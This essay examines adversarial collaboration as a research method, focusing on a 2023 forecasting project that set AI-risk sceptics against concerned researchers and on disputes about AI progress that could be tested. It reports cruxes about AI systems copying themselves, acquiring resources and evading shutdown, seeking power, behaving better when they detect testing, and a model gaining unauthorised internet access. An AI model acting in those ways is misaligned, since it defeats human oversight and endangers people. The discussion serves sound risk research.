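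An ordinary adversarial collaboration works better when a few precise theories make opposite predictions about the same situation, especially if each measurement is expensive. Cogitate needed seven laboratories and three kinds of brain recording for one set of images, so sampling hundreds of variations would have been impossible. An integrative experiment is better when data are cheap to collect and the main question is when an effect occurs, as with accuracy prompts or teamwork. The combined version is most useful when a question about when an effect occurs is also politically charged, because each camp then has a reason to leave out inconvenient conditions.

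### A trial of the method

Participants tend to rate their joint papers highly, but Isch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of quality. American Scientist proposes that researchers check whether the findings of published collaborations are more valid and reliable. The comparison would be worth making, but it would be biased in the method's favour, because adversaries who finish a project together are probably more open-minded than average and may have chosen an easier dispute.

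A randomised trial would avoid this. A funder would recruit pairs of rival camps that were willing to work either together or separately. Before being randomly assigned, each pair would list conditions in which their theories could be tested. Half the pairs would then run a joint study with an arbiter, while in the other half each camp would run its own preregistered study. Every pair would get the same total budget, including staff time, and a promise that its work would be published whatever the results.

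Neutral laboratories would later test a random selection of the listed conditions. Beforehand, scientists outside the dispute would read whatever the pair had published and estimate the probability of each possible result. Their forecasts would show how much the papers had taught them:

forecast error = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is coded as 1 if the predicted result occurs and 0 if it does not. If joint studies are more informative, their readers should make smaller errors when predicting it. The comparison must include pairs who quarrel and publish nothing, because funders pay for those projects too. The researchers should also record how long each project took.

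The number of disputes needed depends on how large a benefit the trial has to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual level of significance, the approximate formula is:

disputes per group = 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

Detecting a medium difference of 0.5 would require 64 disputes in each group, or 128 in total. Isch and colleagues listed only 17 publications from more than three decades. If rivals in all 60 debates on Ceci and colleagues' list agreed to take part, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.73 or more. The cheapest way to begin would be with short online studies and early-career pairs, at about $5,000 per dispute, the amount the Pennsylvania project already offers. Data collection for 128 disputes would cost about $640,000, excluding arbiters, staff time and the neutral laboratories.

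## What happened when the method was tried on AI risk?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to human survival for specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The two sides had incentives to share their best arguments over four months of discussion, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

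Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before and could not absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. When he wrote this in July 2023, the institute had already run a smaller project on AI alone, in April and May. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes that project as an adversarial collaboration. Philip Tetlock, a long-standing advocate of the method, is a co-author.

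### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The organisers recruited two groups of eleven. The sceptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, all of whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, suggested the first candidates.

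The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. A collapse counted if it began before 2100 and world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The sceptics first read essays that make the case for concern. Both groups then argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, the two summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of the calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange became combative. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with outside experts, including one from the AI company DeepMind.

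The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so the people with the higher forecasts had less time to examine the arguments against those forecasts.

### Two months later

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
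|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, by both median and mean, because the concerned group's forecasts fell. The sceptics' forecasts hardly changed, with a slightly higher median and a slightly lower mean. The lowest starting figure was a typing error.

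Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk after GPT-4's release. Only one explicitly credited the project's discussions and forecasting exercises, which had drawn attention to futures where AI takes control without quickly killing everyone. Among the sceptics, five forecasts rose and four fell, not counting the corrected typing error.

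A strict definition of catastrophe could have exaggerated the disagreement, since an AI that killed nearly everyone might still leave enough survivors to rebuild. So the organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median sceptic put the chance of this before 2100 at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

### Closer over a thousand years

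At a participant's suggestion, the organisers added a survey about a wider set of harms over a longer period. These included extinction, AI halving the world's population, and AI reducing people's rating of their own lives in the median country to below 4 out of 10 (it was about 5.7 in 2020–2022). The table gives each group's median probability that at least one of these harms would happen in each period.

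| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics put the chance of severe harm over the whole thousand years at about 30%, and the concerned group put it at about 40%. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40% rather than 30%, because medians for separate questions need not be consistent.

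Both groups also expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic said 2450, and the median concerned participant said 2045. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

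The two groups' totals were similar, but they disagreed about what would go wrong. The sceptics' median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, against 12% for the other group. For people using AI to make life miserable without a collapse in population, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%. "Sceptic" is a relative label, since one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

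### How much is a question worth?

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates, nearly all about whether some event would happen by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they worked on for about an hour.

For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if the event happened. The organisers calculated the chance of catastrophe if it did not happen, which follows from the other figures:

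P(catastrophe if no event) = [P(catastrophe) − P(event) × P(catastrophe if event)] ÷ P(no event)

This calculation also exposed mistakes, since some answers implied a probability below zero. The organisers asked those participants to revise their figures and eventually discarded 13 of 647 sets of forecasts as impossible or highly implausible.

They then needed a measure of how much a person would learn from the answer. They used a logarithmic scale, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On this scale, the gain from replacing an old probability with a new one is:

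gain(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log[(1 − new) ÷ (1 − old)]

The value of information is the average gain over the two possible answers:

value of information = P(event) × gain if it happens + P(no event) × gain if it does not

The project's strongest crux, for example, concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests whether advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things: make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The table shows the answers of two participants under the aliases Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (from the concerned group).

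| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

With logarithms to base 10, Yael's gain is 0.0066 if evaluators find the abilities and 0.0016 if they do not:

0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 = 0.0032

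Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a value of 0.234 for Yael. The METR question has about 1.4% of that value. For Blake, the question has only about 0.01% of the value of certainty, because Blake's forecast would hardly change whichever way it resolved.

### How far would the gap close?

A question can be informative to both people and still leave them as far apart as before. The organisers therefore used a second measure, the value of discrimination, for the expected reduction in disagreement. They first measured the disagreement between two people by adding the gains in both directions:

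disagreement = gain(A's forecast, B's forecast) + gain(B's forecast, A's forecast)

value of discrimination = disagreement now − average disagreement after the answer

To calculate this average, the organisers needed one probability for the event, but Blake and Yael disagreed about that too. They took the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22.2%. The disagreement between Blake and Yael is 0.493 now. It would rise to 0.696 if evaluators found the abilities and fall to 0.401 if they did not:

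0.493 − (0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401) = 0.026

That is about 5% of the present disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a narrowing of 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.5. Averaging the gaps directly in percentage points gives about 1.0. Either way, the best near-term question the project found would leave almost all of the gap.

The gap between the two forecasts would shrink only if evaluators did not find the abilities, because Yael would then become less worried. If evaluators found them, both forecasts would rise, but Yael's would rise much more, so the gap would widen.

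Yael should expect no change on average. At Yael's own 31.5% chance of the event, the possible rise and fall cancel out, so the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. At Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The expected convergence therefore depends on their disagreement about how likely the event is. Another pair disagreed much more about this, with a sceptic at 1% and a concerned participant at 55%, and the same question would be expected to remove 23% of their disagreement.

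### The strongest cruxes

Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gave 121 pairs. For 49 of them, the METR question, in either its ten-minute or its one-hour version, would reduce disagreement more than any other question about events by 2030. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs. The table shows the expected change in the median pair's disagreement for some of the main questions.

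| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' median chance | Concerned group's median chance | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | Shrinks by 5.4% |
| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car from instructions | 5% | 20% | Shrinks by 2.8% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | Shrinks by 2.1% |
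| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | Shrinks by 2.0% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% | Shrinks by 1.4% |
| The US carries out at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | 15% | 65% | Grows by 7.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | Grows by 10.3% |

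The median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6% if three of five particular alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, became much less worried. The median sceptic's forecast would not change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, and doubt that participants simply planned to copy their peers.

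Many popular topics made no difference to the median person's estimate of the risk in either group, including faster economic growth in the United States by 2030 and a law requiring tests of AI systems before release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the project's data and code, gives an example from a sceptic under the alias Eve. Eve saw a 15% chance of a set of serious cyberattacks, many of them relying on AI, but put the risk of extinction at 3% whether or not they happened.

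Participants also disagreed about whether some events would be good or bad news. When asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, the concerned group gave a median forecast of 43% and the sceptics 2%. Every concerned participant thought it more likely than any sceptic did. But ten of the 22 participants would become more worried if it happened, eight would become less so, and four would not change their forecast. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

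The METR question caused a similar split. If evaluators found the abilities, Kim, a sceptic, would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%. Ume, a concerned participant, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system powerful enough to pass such a test, and willing to show it, would probably be on our side.

The rankings are less certain than their decimal places make them look. When the organisers resampled the participants to see how much depended on chance, many questions changed rank, although the METR question stayed near the top for the concerned group. The forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast was that, if these disasters happened, the risk of existential catastrophe would be 37%. After about an hour on a nearly identical question, the median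 was 17%, below the group's starting forecast.

### Why didn't they converge?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two sides had failed to understand each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and their accounts of the opposing case mostly matched what their opponents wrote. They call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in one place and "strong" evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because nobody asked participants whether the other side had described their views fairly, which is the first commitment in Kahneman's conception of the method. Some volunteered that it had not. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

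Judging by the cruxes, different expectations about the next few years explain little of the gap. But the organisers asked about each event separately. Several of these events could easily happen together, and several surprises might change people's views much more than any one of them would. Nobody forecast what they would think in that case, so the 5% figure is not a limit on what participants could learn by 2030.

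The evidence for disagreement about the longer term is better. The two groups thought it about equally likely that AI with broad mental abilities would exist by 2100, but their dates for AI displacing humans were four centuries apart. In interviews and written comments, sceptics attributed the delay to important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the time businesses take to adopt a technology. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act in the world through people or computer networks, without robots.

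They also disagreed about goals. Sceptics thought an AI could have a vast range of aims, few of which would require killing everyone. Concerned participants thought an AI with almost any ambitious aim would have a reason to take resources that people need and to remove people who might interfere.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of these differences to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each side also argued that the other's outcome needed a long chain of events. If five independent things must all happen for humanity to die out, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If five such things must all happen for humanity to survive, the risk is about 97%. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the dispute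 is about which outcome to treat as the default.

The worldview explanation has the least direct support, because the organisers inferred it from what people wrote about AI. One reader of the summary objected that the concerned group's greater trust in long theoretical arguments reflects a general worldview only if they reason that way about other subjects too. Otherwise it could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another reader answered that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, since there are no past examples to use. The objector accepted this but thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that it was a bad sign that this one had failed to persuade good forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues list the same issue for future research. They could test it by giving the same people a dispute on another topic.

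### Arguments without an experiment

In the collaborations on memory or consciousness, the adversaries had to respond to results that neither side controlled, while the participants here mostly had only each other's arguments to respond to. News about GPT-4 and government policy supplied new evidence during the project, but nobody had chosen it as a test. A failure to converge is therefore less surprising than it would be after an experiment. If both sides had already heard the main arguments, hearing them again gave them little reason to change their minds.

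If the answer to the main question is no, the forecasts can't be scored until 2100, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be alive to score them. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions about the next two years or less. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over several decades.

Participants stated in advance, in numbers, how an outcome would change their view. This was an improvement on many laboratory collaborations because it makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. But people may not react as they expect. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet several lowered those forecasts when governments began to pay attention.

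### Who took part, and what would count?

The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly and left out those in between. This makes sense for studying a disagreement, but 20% is therefore not an estimate of what AI experts in general believe. Open Philanthropy's role is also a weakness. It paid for the work, suggested participants and supplied reading, and its researchers were to decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. A panel chosen by both sides would have been more clearly neutral.

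Critics of the 2022 tournament had said that its experts did not know enough about machine learning or could not argue the case for concern well. Rosenberg and colleagues reply that this time they included people whom Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended or approved, and that specialists came to answer the sceptics' questions. This addresses the complaint that nobody presented the case properly, but it doesn't show that another eleven concerned researchers would have persuaded the sceptics as little, or changed their own minds as little.

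One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the website LessWrong also questioned the wording of the METR crux, and thought that "avoiding shutdown" could describe two very different tests. The reader argued that, for a model that needs specialised hardware, one of these tests would be far harder than the other abilities on the list and would take a team of human engineers. Two concerned participants had also thought that avoiding shutdown was the hardest part. Some sceptics had the opposite worry, that a model could meet the conditions only barely, in an artificial test.

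The full wording partly resolves this. It requires real-world conditions or a close simulation, lets the evaluators set the standard of success, and sends conflicting verdicts to an expert panel. But participants still had to guess how strict the evaluators would be. Someone who already fears AI may picture a model that defies a government, while a sceptic may picture one that meets the criteria only on a technicality. Their forecasts would then differ even if they would react in the same way to the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that better wording would reduce this problem but not remove it.

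## Which disagreements about AI risk could rivals test together?

The adversaries in the 2023 project had little to respond to except the news and each other's arguments. Earlier collaborations made more progress when the rivals predicted different results for something they could soon observe, and when they agreed on the test's auxiliary assumptions beforehand. It also helped if people without a stake gathered the data, though Latham and Erez managed with a mediator instead.

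One of the 2023 cruxes shows why the judge matters. The question was whether the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend would have a theoretical solution by 2030, as judged by a panel chosen by the concerned side. Rosenberg and colleagues report that a "yes" would cut the median concerned participant's forecast of catastrophe to 2% but leave the median sceptic's forecast unchanged.

The table applies the three conditions to four disputes about AI.

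| Dispute | Different predictions about something observable soon? | Agreed assumptions? | Neutral data? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Yes, if rivals give numbers | Not yet | Possible outside the companies | Partly testable now |
| Whether misconduct in tests predicts conduct in use | Yes | Not yet | Only with access to company records | Testable with access |
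| Whether advanced AI will spread slowly | Only for today's AI | Disputed | Yes | Weakly testable |
| Whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century | No | No | None before the event | Fails |

### A joint statement by two camps

In April 2025 two widely read works gave opposing accounts of where AI is heading. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change, like the change that followed electricity or the internet. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen) published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

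Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and cheaper. The two camps agreed that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also thought AI might outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

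On policy, they agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue human goals, that AI should not control critical systems, and that independent auditors should examine it. They also said that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous.

They did not settle how far benchmark scores carry over to real work, or whether the need for real-world feedback will limit the pace of progress. They also disagreed about whether other safeguards could contain an AI much more capable than people if its goals were wrong.

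The statement contains no agreed test, so it is not an adversarial collaboration. Some of the group had spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. They said they were still working together on ways to measure which future is approaching.

Rivals can also agree on a forecast that turns out badly. All of them expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Ten months after that forecast, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The forecasters could reply that mathematics is not science, or that people chose the problem, but their forecast now looks much less likely to hold.

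The wider dispute includes claims that no measurement could settle. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six theses from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Rivals could at least collect relevant data on two of them, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Two others, about whether to give "speculative" or distant risks a low priority, depend partly on how much people should spend to guard against an uncertain harm.

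Even a clear promise to change one's mind can fail as a test if it sets no threshold. According to a commenter in the online discussion *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that OpenAI now sells agents that browse, send email and make purchases. Whether they "work" depends on how often they fail, and the condition, as the commenter reports it, sets no error rate.

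### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this question in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants often talked past each other because they pictured the process of automation differently. Some expected each improvement to speed up the next, until AI multiplied the pace of research a thousandfold. Others expected the tasks AI cannot do to slow the whole process.

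The second picture follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Suppose AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster. Research speeds up only 4.8 times, because people still do the other 20% at the old pace. If AI does 99% of the work, research speeds up about 50 times. So the two camps can agree that AI now does 80% of the work and still disagree about whether it will ever do the rest. On a third view, people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so they always have something to contribute.

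This is why Toner and colleagues doubt that new data alone will resolve the argument. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, one camp sees a lasting weakness and the other sees a software problem that will soon be fixed. Toner and colleagues still recommend tracking several indicators, including how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI, and whether researchers keep having to take on new tasks as AI takes over old ones. The second indicator is more useful for a joint test because the camps expect different results. But the companies hold most of this information and have a stake in how it looks.

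Outsiders can run a narrower test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers. They gave AI agents six days and $3,000 of model credits to answer each question, then asked the original researchers to grade the results as conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it.

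The test came from one side of the dispute, since Kapoor and Narayanan are both authors and none of the *AI 2027* authors took part. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, there were only two of them, and developers have since released stronger models, but those models seem to have similar weaknesses. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that recent models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts at research tasks. This is compatible with the Navier–Stokes result, because a computer can check a proof more easily than it can check whether a research question was worth asking.

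### Does misconduct in tests predict conduct in use?

The joint statement's authors agree that tests often miss cases where an AI system's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. Researchers can still disagree about whether tests overstate or understate misconduct. A sceptic may expect less misconduct in ordinary use than in tests, on the view that contrived tests provoke misconduct that would hardly ever occur otherwise. A more worried researcher may expect more misconduct in ordinary use, because they think systems behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them.

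The main obstacle is that observers may not detect misconduct equally well in tests and in use. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of tasks in both settings, but observers catch 80% of cases in tests and only 20% in use. They will record rates of 0.8% and 0.2%, which would wrongly support the sceptic's view that tests exaggerate the problem. Rivals would first need to measure detection, for example by planting known cases of misconduct in both sets of records and counting how many the observers find.

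They could also compare several systems. If the systems that misbehave most in tests also misbehave most in ordinary use, tests are a useful warning even when the rates differ. Companies hold the records of ordinary use, so an independent auditor would need access to those records while protecting users' privacy. Both camps in the joint statement want independent audits, so they have a reason to ask for that access together.

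### Why the largest question fails

*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments by optimists and pessimists on a popular podcast and concluded that the two sides differ mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. That is encouraging, since adversarial collaboration works poorly on disputes over values, but a factual prediction about 2100 is still hard to test.

Intermediate evidence can't be expected to move a confident sceptic far, either. A consistent forecaster's expected future forecast must equal the present one. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 1%:

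0.1% ÷ 1% = 10%

Rosenberg and colleagues use this point to help explain why the 2023 cruxes were expected to change the sceptics' views so little. It means that any test the sceptics consider fair will, by their own estimate, probably leave their views about the same, but it doesn't mean that they are right.

### The 2023 cruxes in December 2026

Most of the cruxes have deadlines around 2030, but events have already made some of them outdated. The table gives each group's median forecast from 2023.

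| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | Met, subject to a panel's ruling |
| AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% | Disputable |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | Disputable |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% | To be judged in 2030, but close in a similar contest |

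The mathematical list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, such as Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The dispute could matter because the question requires that the key pieces of the solution came from prompting an AI system. But one solution is enough, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

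The sceptics had rated such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had, so their forecast was better. Neither group had said it would change their view of the risk much. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved one of the problems and about 24% if it did not.

The answer to the coding question depends on what "reliably" and "bug-free" mean. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes AI moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. That is far more than 10,000 lines, but software of this size almost always has bugs, whoever writes it.

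The question about disabling a system has a similar problem. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. A concerned participant might count this as an attempt to disable a system that sought power, while a sceptic could say that pausing training is not an attempt to disable a system, or that gaining access is not seeking power.

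The forecasting question is about 2030 itself. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie. The gap between them had been much larger in 2025, although the question is about a single system rather than a team of bots.

The project's strongest crux, the METR question, runs until the end of 2030. The answer will be "yes" only if the evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, so an isolated incident would not be enough.

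Rosenberg and colleagues published the participants' forecasts under aliases, and the figures end in 2023, so readers cannot tell from them who has changed their mind since. The organisers could ask the same 22 people again. Participants' conditional forecasts in effect recorded how they expected to update, so the organisers could use the mathematical result to check whether they did. Because so much else has happened since 2023, participants would have to say what changed their forecasts as well as by how much. In 2030 the outcomes will also show which group forecast the near future better, though Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much weight that should give to the group's forecasts for 2100.

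### Arguments that no experiment can reach

Some of the 2023 dispute was about whether to treat survival or extinction as the default. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other's claim was the extraordinary one.

McQueen and Müller designed their template for theoretical adversarial collaboration, published in July 2026, for disputes that experiments cannot readily resolve. One person is the advocate of a theory and the other its critic. The procedure has five steps:

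1. They identify the theory's weak points and agree on what kind of argument would change their minds.
2. The critic states the strongest version of the theory and practises defending it, while the advocate corrects mistakes.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that none comes from a misunderstanding.
4. The advocate answers with ideas already in the published theory. They repeat the third and fourth steps as often as necessary.
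5. They finish when the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has saved the theory, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs revision or new ideas. Both can happen, for different objections.

The template grew out of two linked projects in which McQueen and Müller exchanged roles. They report the second in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026). McQueen, a realist, believes that a physical world exists independently of observers. Müller defends "algorithmic idealism", in which the momentary states of observers are fundamental and the shared physical world emerges from them. In this view, an observer's next state is more probable if a short computer program could produce it from the present one.

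Much of their argument was about Boltzmann brains. In a large enough universe, random fluctuations might occasionally form a brain that has a lifetime of false memories and falls apart almost at once. If such brains outnumber ordinary ones, you might conclude that you are probably one of them. Müller's theory avoids this conclusion because it makes sudden disintegration improbable, since that is not a simple continuation of a life of orderly memories.

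McQueen objected that an observer's state includes more than conscious experience. An insect's nervous system may register the edge of a table before the insect is aware of it. Similarly, a Boltzmann brain's state might contain traces of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable after all. Müller replied that a brain formed by chance would almost never have an informative connection with its surroundings, even in its unconscious parts.

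Müller accepted two objections, that his theory needs a clearer account of what its probabilities mean and of how observers should form expectations when they know only part of their own state. He kept both of its main postulates. McQueen and Müller call the collaboration a success but leave readers to decide whether the theory has met the challenge. They were judging their own work, and their template came partly from this project, so other people still need to test it. Even so, the exchange produced specific admissions that an ordinary reply to a critic might not have.

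McQueen and Müller do not discuss AI, so applying their template to it is only a suggestion. A good candidate is the concerned group's argument that almost any ambitious goal would give an AI reason to harm people. A sceptic would first have to defend that argument well enough to satisfy someone who believes it. The sceptic might then object that an AI could lose less by trading with people than by fighting them. If the advocate had to add an assumption, such as that the AI was powerful enough to win while losing little, the pair would have a revision worth publishing, and other researchers might be able to test the new assumption.

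### An illustration: do benchmark gains carry over to research?

The following joint test is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It examines how far better benchmark scores mean better research, which the joint statement left open. The fast camp expects benchmark gains to carry over strongly to open-ended work, while the slow camp expects them to carry over weakly.

A neutral team, approved by both camps and independent of AI companies, recruits the researchers who wrote 100 unpublished AI papers. The team gives each paper's central question to two AI models. The newer model must score much higher than the older one on a research engineering benchmark that both camps accept. The fast camp chooses the software and the time limit, so that it cannot blame either one afterwards.

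Three outside experts grade each paper without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it, and no expert sees two papers on the same question. The measure is the share of questions on which the AI's paper scores at least as well as the human one:

gain = newer model's share − older model's share

The neutral team also slips in some human-written papers to which it has added serious flaws. If the experts don't mark these down, both camps agree to discard the result. Otherwise, they use the preregistered table below.

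| Gain | Fast camp's probability | Slow camp's probability | Agreed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points or more | 60% | 10% | Bayes factor of 6 for the fast camp |
| Between 10 and 30 points | 30% | 30% | Favours neither |
| 10 points or less | 10% | 60% | Bayes factor of 6 for the slow camp |

Someone who was 80% confident in the fast camp's view should lower that confidence to 40% after a gain of 10 points or less. If the two models' shares were 10% and 30%, the margin of error on the gain would be about 11 points, so a result near a boundary would need a second round. At $3,000 in model credits per attempt, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the 200 attempts would cost up to $600,000, plus the experts' time and the computing power for experiments.

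A large gain would weaken the argument that benchmarks reveal little about research. It would not show that AI progress is about to explode, because a shortage of computing power or another bottleneck could still hold it back. A small gain would make it harder to treat rising scores as a sign that AI will soon automate the field.
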